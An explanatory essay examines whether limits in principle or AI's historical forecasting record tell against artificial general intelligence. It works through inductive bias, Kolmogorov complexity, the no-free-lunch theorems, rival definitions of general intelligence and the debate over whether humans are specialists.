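# Limits of general intelligence, and why machine learning has fallen short of expectations

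## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly all the cognitive tasks humans can. There is no agreed test for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) replied in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, an essay for educators, that the launch did not prove AGI had arrived. Researchers have tried to build such machines since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. People have doubted for about as long that they would succeed soon, or at all.

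The doubters rely mostly on two arguments. The first is that general intelligence has limits in principle. They name something that a generally intelligent machine would supposedly have to do, such as learn any task, settle any mathematical question or model a living body. They then cite a result from mathematics, computer science or biology that rules this out, and conclude that no machine will be generally intelligent. The second argument is historical. Many who attended the Dartmouth workshop expected machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. No such machines appeared in that time, and disappointed funders cut their support in periods that the field calls AI winters. The doubters argue that today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones in their optimism and their stake in it, so the public should discount their predictions.

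Either argument can be wrong even if the other is right. AT&T began selling a video telephone service in 1970 but gave it up after finding few customers. Video calls became ordinary decades later, so the company had promised a possible technology too early. European princes paid alchemists for centuries to turn lead into gold by chemical means, which cannot be done. So neither a run of broken promises nor steady funding shows whether a goal can be reached. The two arguments also lead to different conclusions, since a limit in principle would mean the goal can never be reached, whereas a poor forecasting record means only that a forecast deserves less weight.

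The record gives some support to the idea of a hidden limit, since such a limit would explain the failures. That support is weaker if the failures would have happened anyway. If human-level AI needs anything like the computing power of present systems, forecasts of it for the 1970s would have failed whether or not a limit exists, so their failure is weak evidence for one.

Both arguments now have to hold for systems far stronger than the chatbots of 2023. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities used a computer to verify a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof, wrote that the company's model Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*,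 2026). The same month, The Indian Express reported an outside estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). However, the evaluators disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

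### How a machine learns from examples

For its first decades, AI was largely symbolic, meaning that programmers wrote rules for handling symbols and the machine applied them. Logic Theorist, the program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented at Dartmouth, was a fixed script of this sort. In machine learning, which produced the systems now in dispute, a procedure works out the rules from examples. Objections to symbolic AI therefore do not always apply to machine learning. For example, critics of symbolic AI could argue that nobody will ever write down everything a person knows, but machine learning does not require anyone to do so, and its critics usually object instead to what the examples leave out.

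Suppose a program has to estimate the prices of flats, and its training data consist of three sales: 40 square metres for 200,000 euros, 60 for 300,000 and 80 for 400,000. The program multiplies the floor area by an adjustable number *w*, the price per square metre in thousands of euros. It starts with a guess, say *w* = 2, and gets 80,000, 120,000 and 160,000 euros. These estimates are all too low, so it raises *w*. At *w* = 6 they are all too high, so it lowers *w*, and it continues in smaller steps until the errors vanish at *w* = 5. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, learns in broadly the same way, but the largest have at least billions of adjustable numbers, called "weights". A language model estimates the next piece of a text instead of a price.

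Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. Asked about a flat of 70 square metres, the program answers 350,000 euros, which seems sensible. But the three sales do not force that answer. With *a* for the floor area and the price in thousands of euros, this formula fits them just as exactly:

price = 5*a* + 0.1(*a* − 40)(*a* − 60)(*a* − 80)

The added term is zero at 40, 60 and 80 square metres. At 70 it is −300, which lowers the estimate to 50,000 euros. Both formulas fit the data equally well. The program gave the sensible answer because its designer allowed it only one kind of rule, a fixed price per square metre.

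A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others, and every learner needs one. In a neural network, the bias comes partly from the design, even though no one stated it explicitly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences and found that it favoured those that a short formula can generate. Untrained networks of the same family, with random weights, showed the same preference.

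The three flats came from some larger population, perhaps all the flats sold in one city last year. That population is the training distribution. A distribution shift occurs when people use a system on cases unlike those in the training distribution, for example when someone asks the program about a castle, or about the same city after a crash in prices. The rule of 5,000 euros per square metre may be right for every flat in the training distribution but useless for the castle. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this failure from that of a learner whose bias does not suit its problem. A learner whose bias suits its problem can still fail after a shift.

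A preference for simple rules helps only if the data have simple patterns. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs *x*. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The shortest program that prints the record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the whole record.

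Patterns are rare among all possible strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* − *k* bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of strings that some program shortens by *k* bits or more is below 2¹⁻ᵏ. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, and 21 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Nearly every string is therefore patternless, and seeing half of such a string does not help a learner predict the other half.

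Real-world data look quite different. No algorithm can compute *K*(*x*) for every string, but any successful compression puts an upper bound on it, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. They took sets of labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. If a network gives high probability to the correct labels, they can be stored in few bits, at most −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ*|*xᵢ*) + 2, where *p*(*yᵢ*|*xᵢ*) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label *yᵢ* of example *xᵢ*. To this they added the number of bits needed to describe the network itself, since a big network could otherwise store the labels by memorising them. Random labels with *C* possible values would take about log₂ *C* bits each, whatever the network. On most of the tables of data they tried, and on two standard collections of small photographs, the total was far lower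 than for random labels, because the labels had a pattern and the networks had found enough of it to save more bits than their own description required.

### Three kinds of limit

"AI cannot do this" may be a claim about every possible machine, about one way of building them, or about what someone can afford.

Mathematics and physics limit every machine. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This problem is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it, even with unlimited time and memory. Other problems are solvable in principle but intractable, meaning that every algorithm for them takes too long once the problem is large enough. Faster computers can solve only slightly larger cases of these problems.

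A limit on one method can be just as rigorous but much less important. For example, the simplest artificial neuron multiplies two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ (each 0 or 1) by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. No choice of weights and threshold makes it compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. Their sum therefore exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so the sum can't exceed *t*. This is a contradiction, so no amount of training data can make the neuron compute this function. Three such neurons in two layers can compute it.

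Limits of the last kind concern money, data and time: how much text people have written, how many chips factories can make, how much electricity a site can draw, and how long investors will wait. These limits are real, but they change over time. Engineers can also get around them by raising a system's sample efficiency, so that it reaches the same skill with less data or practice.

These limits have very different consequences for a forecast of AGI. If no machine can be generally intelligent, AGI will never arrive. If one method cannot get there, the date depends on when somebody finds another, which is hard to predict but could be soon. A shortage of chips or data delays AGI for as long as the shortage lasts. People arguing about AI often confuse these claims, typically by concluding that because present systems fail at something, all machines must.

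### Four questions to ask of an alleged limit

1. Is it proved, or at least well supported?
2. Does it apply to the problems of the actual world?
3. Does it bind below human level?
4. Does it bind machines but not brains?

An argument that AGI is impossible needs a yes to all four questions, but a shortage or a weak method is enough to argue that AGI is merely some way off.

Some "impossibility" results about AI have not been proved. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results that bear on AI and notes whether each had been proved. It lists Gödel's and Turing's theorems as proved, without qualification. It lists Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, as unproved, and the "uncontrollability of AI" as proved only "under degenerate conditions". It lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proved,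 but with a query about what "superhuman" means. The survey is about AI safety and does not argue against AGI. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour which achieves its goals is computable.

A proved limit may concern problems that nobody has. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged evenly over every possible problem. By the count given earlier, almost all of those problems are patternless, whereas the data people want machines to learn from have patterns. Nobody disputes the proof, but Goldblum and colleagues dispute that its even average has much to do with real-world tasks.

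How high a limit on machine intelligence is matters as much as whether it exists. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, even though no computer can play perfectly by listing every possible game, because there are far too many. Many impossibility results likewise rule out perfect performance but still allow very good performance. According to the good regulator theorem, for instance, the simplest of the best possible controllers must contain a model of the system it controls, but Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a controller can be good enough without being one of the best. Humans don't perform any of the tasks that define AGI perfectly, so ruling out perfection does not prevent machines from matching them.

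Anyone who claims that a limit holds machines below human level must explain how brains escape it, which is harder than it looks. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe one large family of limits as the difficulty of choosing among possibly endless explanations from finite experience. Infants face this difficulty as much as neural networks do. Evolution may plausibly have given infants a good inductive bias, but anyone who relies on that explanation must also show that engineers cannot give a machine an equally good one.

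The limit on what a single artificial neuron can compute meets nearly every test for an obstacle to AGI. It has been proved, the function the neuron cannot compute is useful in practice, and brains don't share the limit, since even a child can do the task. But machines with a second layer of neurons can also compute the function, so the limit applies to one method and is not an obstacle to AGI.

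## What "general intelligence" means and whether humans have it

Anyone who argues that general intelligence is impossible or far off has to define it. Researchers use the term to mean at least three things: succeeding in every environment that a computer could simulate, learning new skills from little practice, and doing what people do or what employers pay them to do. A limit on one of these abilities does not necessarily apply to the others.

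### Success in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. A more intelligent player also keeps track of the results and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

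Their formula adds up an agent's results over all such games and situations:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything it has observed, done and earned so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule (possibly involving chance) that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
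- *E* is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, measured in bits.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They halved the weight for each extra bit of complexity, which makes a 20-bit environment count about a million times as much as a 40-bit one. Specialized programs therefore score badly. If the shortest description of chess takes 500 bits, flawless chess adds at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to the total score. A crude program that only records which actions have brought rewards gains a little in almost every simple environment, and Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the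 world chess champion in 1997.

The weights are open to dispute. *K* depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would get a large weight. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the language is simple. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reason. No algorithm computes *K*, so none computes Υ, and any practical test could only approximate it.

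Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but thought that human universal intelligence might be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", because much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from the human senses. A low score would not mean much in daily life, though. Describing a conversation takes a far longer program than describing a coin game, so the formula gives almost no weight to most of what people are good at.

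### Learning a lot from a little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a developer can produce skill at a known task by writing the solution into the program or supplying enough training data. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2, in a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

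Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it receives in training. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that cannot be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If memorising the training cases is enough to pass the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for passing.

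Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 200 in training, while another starts with 500 and gains 400. Their totals are 0.3 and 0.9 of the solution's length. If they reach the same skill and everything else is equal, the first scores three times as high because it needed a third as much information.

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet chooses human ones. He considers universal intelligence the wrong goal because people can only recognise and value intelligence within some range of tasks. He writes that human intelligence is "general" only "in a limited sense", and compares it to physical fitness. A body that evolved for running on the savannah can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but can't survive on Venus.

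### Doing what people do

Most public claims about AGI use looser definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes several. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues (2024) require it to perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

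A system can meet one of these definitions and fall short on another. Software could do most paid work better than the staff because it trained on millions of examples of each job, yet need ten thousand games to learn a card game that a child picks up in five. It would meet the Charter's definition but score poorly on Chollet's, while the child would score well on Chollet's but not meet the Charter's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, the kind used in his ARC-AGI benchmarks.

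### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading researchers argued in public about whether the term "general intelligence" means anything. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". People play chess badly, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible continuations, he said.

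Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he wrote that brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", and that such an architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a suitable one can run any program.) As for chess, Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

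Hassabis is right that the two notions differ, but the appeal to Turing machines doesn't show that people are generally intelligent. A home computer from 1980 could also run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. People differ from that computer in how much they learn with the time and memory they have. His point about the 747 is better evidence of that ability.

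### The case that humans are specialists

LeCun's side of the argument appeared in full in February 2026, when he, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv published their paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People do badly at many tasks outside that range, or can't do them at all, and practice doesn't change this.
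3. They fail to notice because they judge themselves by human standards.
4. So human intelligence is not general, and it makes no sense to call a machine "general" for matching it.

The claim about evolution is plausible. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers (Moravec's paradox). Chollet accepts the claim but stresses that evolution also selected for adaptability, which is why people can learn linear algebra and the piano.

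Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people do badly outside their range, using the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player ever but loses easily to ordinary chess programs. They conclude that he is "not objectively good at chess" and only looks good beside other people. That may be true, but it concerns how well people play. Generality is about how many things they can learn, so a creature that was mediocre at everything would still be general. Carlsen learned chess even though none of his ancestors needed it to survive.

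Chollet reports that people asked for the shortest route through a small set of points come close to the best answer almost at once, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a rule that goes to the farthest remaining point each time. The two tasks are similar in form, but only the first resembles finding one's way. LeCun gave a more drastic example in a 2019 interview, quoted in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon rearranged an infant's fibres in some fixed order, the brain would receive exactly the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He was describing a hypothetical operation, but if he is right, human vision depends on a strong inductive bias about which signals belong together.

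There is also some evidence that human intelligence has blind spots. Yampolskiy lists tasks that narrow AI systems had already done and that he thinks people could never learn to do unaided, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. However, people built those systems, so whether such tasks lie outside human intelligence depends on whether a person's tools count as part of it.

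Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis by saying they are not confusing the two notions, because people have neither kind of intelligence. People can't act intelligently in all computable environments, and they can't adapt to every computable task. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they call far from obvious, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

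The sliver is certainly tiny. A grid of 300 squares, each black or white, has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost every rule that assigns a yes or no to each pattern is as random as a record of coin tosses. No brain or computer could store such a rule, and nobody has a use for one. Counting possible problems therefore rules out universality for every finite machine, but it has no bearing on the claim that people can learn an unusually wide range of the tasks that come up in practice, which is closer to what Hassabis meant by "extremely general".

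### Does human specialisation limit machines?

If people are specialists, their specialisation is broad enough for everything they do, including mathematics, plumbing and aircraft design. A machine with the same specialisation could do these things too. That people are specialists is no reason to think only a brain could have this specialisation, so it cannot show that machines will stay below human level.

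Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that it does. They want to replace AGI with another goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They call the goal potentially realisable, but it requires more than AGI does. If AGI means being able to do, or learn to do, roughly what people can, any SAI system would already be AGI, even if it had to train a separate copy of itself for each task. Anyone who thinks SAI is possible must therefore accept that AGI in this sense is possible too.

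Goldfeder and colleagues fault other definitions because nobody could assess them, but their own proposal does not define what makes a task useful. Two systems may well learn different skills at different speeds, so without an agreed list of tasks, nobody can tell which adapts faster overall.

Yampolskiy starts from the same premise but ends up more alarmed. He reserves "general" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn. Humans can't do this, so by his definition AGI is far above human level and is the same as superintelligence. He then infers "from definitions" that the change from AGI to superintelligence will be abrupt. But we can't infer how fast a technology will develop from a definition. If anything, the fact that people are specialists is a reason to expect that machines could surpass them. Chollet likewise sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper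 bound.

The premise may still be relevant to timing. If the breadth of human intelligence depends on biases that evolution took a very long time to find, engineers may need years to find substitutes. That would be an obstacle for particular methods, and how large an obstacle is an empirical question.

### General at what?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) restates the complaint about the word as a theorem. In this framework, a claim that a system is AGI must specify a set of tasks, a distribution that gives the share of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The system must then meet nine conditions. One of them, breadth, requires it to reach a pass mark on all but a small share of tasks.

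An example with two tasks shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a system scores 0.9 at translating letters and 0.3 at drawing up staff rotas, and the pass mark is 0.6, so it passes every translation and fails every rota. If the tolerated share of failures is 10%, the same software has breadth in an office where rotas make up 5% of the work but lacks it in one where they make up 15%. The same reasoning applies to any agent that does better at one task than at another, which includes every human being.

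Some of Majumdar's stronger claims go beyond the proofs. Majumdar writes in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, but the proof uses a change larger than the tolerated share of failures. In an office that had no rotas, they would have to become more than a tenth of the work before the system stopped being general. The proof of a companion theorem, that universal robustness is impossible, works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero. Majumdar also argues that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is AGI. But people can still estimate how often a particular system succeeds by testing it on a large sample of tasks.

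The central result is sound, but it doesn't change the prospects of AI. Majumdar writes that the framework "does not argue against progress", and that unqualified claims of AGI are undefined rather than false. Such a claim can be true once someone supplies the missing details. Legg and Hutter did this by choosing the weights 2^(−*K*(μ)), which determine how much each environment matters, and Chollet's formula includes terms for the range of tasks and the value of each. "Human-level intelligence" is much vaguer because it leaves open which humans, with what tools, and how often the system may fail.

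Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". This criticism is fair for a forecast of "AGI by 2030" with no further detail, because no later event could show it to be wrong. It doesn't apply to a forecast that, by 2030, AI systems will do a listed set of jobs at least as well as the people who now hold them, at a stated cost and error rate. Such a forecast may be far too optimistic, but people can check it in 2030.

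## The no-free-lunch theorems and the case for specialised systems

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that a machine could not set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. He wrote that no intelligence is general, and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, disputed this claim in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues also used the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable.

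### What the theorems prove

A learner can get its training cases right by memorising them, so Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counted only errors on other cases. He proved that for any two learners, loosely speaking, each makes fewer of these errors than the other on equally many problems.

A small example shows why. Four kinds of berry grow on an island, and each is either edible or poisonous. A learner knows that the red and blue ones are edible and must guess about the black and white ones. That leaves four possibilities, and the table shows how many of the two guesses are right for each under three strategies.

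| Black berry | White berry | Guess "same as before" | Guess "opposite of before" | Guess "black edible, white poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| edible | poisonous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| poisonous | edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| poisonous | poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each strategy gets four of eight guesses right, or 50%. No learner could do better, because any guess about the black berry is right in exactly two of the four rows. If all rows are equally likely, the red and blue berries provide no evidence about the others.

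Now suppose that berries on one island tend to be alike. Give the first row a probability of 1/2 and the other three 1/6 each. "Same as before" is then right about the black berry with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, and likewise for the white one. "Opposite of before" is right a third of the time. So the tie between learners depends on weighting the rows evenly.

The tie also depends on how one counts errors. Wolpert noted in a working paper that it holds when a guess is either right or wrong, but not when the penalty is the square of the error. If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 gives an average squared error of 10, while always guessing 0 gives 35. This advantage comes from hedging, which requires no training data.

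In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for optimisation, in which a program tries inputs one by one to find the best value of a function. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a program that looks for the lowest value by always moving downhill. Averaged evenly over all possible functions, it does no better than a program that always moves uphill. In nearly all of those functions, the value at one input is unrelated to the values at neighbouring inputs.

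One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user holds back part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that does best on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. The two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem given equal weight.

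### The premise that fails

The theorem is sound, but Chollet's conclusion follows only if a general intelligence must beat guessing on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. No common definition of AGI requires this. People would also average 50% on the berries, so if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply even to universal intelligence, the most demanding notion in the debate, because Legg and Hutter's definition gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite the theorem against such definitions, although their separate argument from finite resources does not rely on it.

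The theorem does not favour specialised systems either. Averaged equally over all possible problems, a chess program, a protein-folding program and random guessing perform the same. A specialised system does better only if its designer knows something about the problems it will face, and a designer may also know something about a very broad range of problems. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that an AGI only has to do well in our universe.

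Wolpert weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool. He does not believe they are equally likely, and he writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating that weighting.

MIRI's reply to Chollet shows how one predictor can be more general than another in spite of the theorem. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for a coin with that bias but useless for other coins. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 7 heads and 93 tails the probability is 8/102, or about 8%. The rule adapts to any fixed bias, and it loses little accuracy on a fair coin because its estimate soon settles near 50%. But if the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails, the estimate only settles near one third, while a person spots the pattern and predicts every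 toss. These advantages would disappear in a world without patterns, but in ours it makes sense to call the person more general than the rule, and the rule more general than the fixed guess.

### Can a learner simply prefer simple answers?

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that weighting all problems evenly is odd. Someone who did this for the colour of the sky would have to think green as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue. Lattimore and Hutter propose giving simple problems more weight, much as Legg and Hutter do for environments, and prove that some learner then beats guessing. They call this result "extremely weak", which is fair, because the learner may need to see all but a fixed number of the cases first and its advantage may be tiny.

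Even in a simple world, a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training data needs examples from the whole range of cases it will face. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the learner trains on the first eight strings, it sees only the label 0, adopts the rule "always 0" and gets the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it trains on, it will very likely find the right rule. With strings this short, the result depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Nobody could run this learner exactly as described, because no algorithm can compute the complexity of every rule.

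Wolpert's answer is that Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorem, since they just assume that simple problems are more likely. He is right about that. He also warns that uneven weights are not enough by themselves, and Lattimore and Hutter agree. Suppose the black and white berries are certain to be alike, with a probability of 1/2 that both are edible and 1/2 that both are poisonous. These weights are very uneven, yet every strategy is back at 50%. What matters is whether the learner's bias fits the weights. In simplified form, Wolpert's formula is

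expected performance = Σ *P*(*f*) × (performance on *f*), summed over every possible problem *f*

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*. The probabilities depend only on the world, and the performance on each problem depends only on the learner. A learner does well if it performs well on the problems that are likely to come up.

Nobody can prove from past data which problems will come up in future. David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century. In Wolpert's version, two universes could give the same results in every experiment so far and differ in the next, and no scientist could tell from the data which one we live in. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that the theorems do not hold under reasonable assumptions, but a broader lesson remains, because any procedure for choosing a method is itself a method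 that someone had to choose. That seems correct, but it applies to human scientists as much as to machines, and scientists have built aircraft and vaccines without solving Hume's problem.

### Evidence that data and networks share a bias

Whether current machines have a bias that fits the world is partly an empirical question, and Goldblum and colleagues tested it in several ways. They began with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If labels are random, then almost certainly no classifier can fit them much better than guessing unless its description is long enough to store many of the answers. With a million random yes/no labels, for example, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save at most about a hundredth of a bit per label. A different learner would do no better, because the data contain nothing to learn. Most of the real data sets they compressed were far from random.

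Goldblum and colleagues then trained small convolutional networks on tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, turning each column of a table into one pixel. Engineers designed these networks for photographs and built in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Pixels made from neighbouring columns had no special connection, so the assumption was useless, but the networks still did well on rows they had not seen.

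Most of this success follows from the simplicity of what the networks learned. A standard result guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network and *n* is the number of training cases. If *K* is 2,000, *n* is 100,000 and δ is 1%, the square root comes to about 0.08. A network that gets 10% of its training cases wrong would then get at most about 18% of new ones wrong, provided that they come from the training distribution. For the networks trained on tables, the guaranteed limit was close to the error that Goldblum and colleagues actually measured.

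GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i* for 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and the probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula grew longer. Larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller ones did. Untrained copies of the older GPT-2 also had this bias, so human writing cannot be its only source, but training made it stronger.

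Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick a suitable learner for each problem, though many people have taken the theorems to mean that an expert must do so. Even if the program compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, there would be a more than 99% chance that the top model's score was within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on new cases.

This result is compatible with the tie between cross-validation and its opposite. If the labels were random, even the best of the 100 million models would almost certainly score close to 50% on the held-back examples, and the user would see that it had learned nothing. In the extremely rare case that it scored high by luck, it would still average 50% on new cases. In practice, models often score far above chance on held-back data and usually do about as well on new cases from the same source. This would be extremely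 unlikely if the problems people give to machines were drawn at random from all possible problems.

Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small image network, which does better on small data sets, with a large one, which does better on large data sets. The combination relied on the large network only as far as the data justified, and it did well on data sets of both sizes. So the choice of learner need not depend on the amount of data either.

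These results undermine the argument from the theorem. But they don't show that a preference for simplicity is all a machine needs to learn as people do, since a learner can do far better than chance and still need thousands of times as many examples as a child. Goldblum and colleagues also admit that transformers, the network design behind current language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many simple procedures. This weakness is specific to that design, and the researchers suggest future versions that could compute for longer on harder problems.

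### The argument from limited resources

A better case for specialised systems, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that every system has limited energy, memory and training. Resources used for one task aren't available for others, so a system that concentrates on one task should beat an equally large system that takes on many. Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry, add that if a system spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share would approach zero.

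The argument about infinitely many tasks holds only if the system has to learn each one separately. A child who has learned long division can divide infinitely many pairs of numbers without practising each pair.

For a finite list of tasks, whether a generalist needs less training than a set of specialists depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten office jobs takes 10 units of training: 6 for skills that all ten require, such as reading, and 4 for the job itself. Training ten specialists from scratch takes 100 units, while training one generalist takes 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. If the jobs have nothing in common, both approaches take 100. If learning one job damages performance on another (negative transfer), the generalist may need more than 100. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks can help one another as well as interfere, so we cannot tell in advance from the argument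 which will happen.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was far more accurate than earlier methods, and its designers built and trained it only for that task. It's a good example of what focus can achieve, but it doesn't show how a general system with the same resources would have done. They also cite language models that send each query through only some of their weights, and interpret this as specialisation inside an apparently general system. That may be right, but the user still has one system that does many things.

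They concede that one AI could match the specialists at folding both proteins and laundry if it "internally recovers specialization". This greatly weakens the argument against AGI, because the usual definitions concern what a system can do and allow it any number of specialised parts. An AGI also doesn't have to beat every specialist, since it could lose to a chess program, as every human does, and still do everything that humans do.

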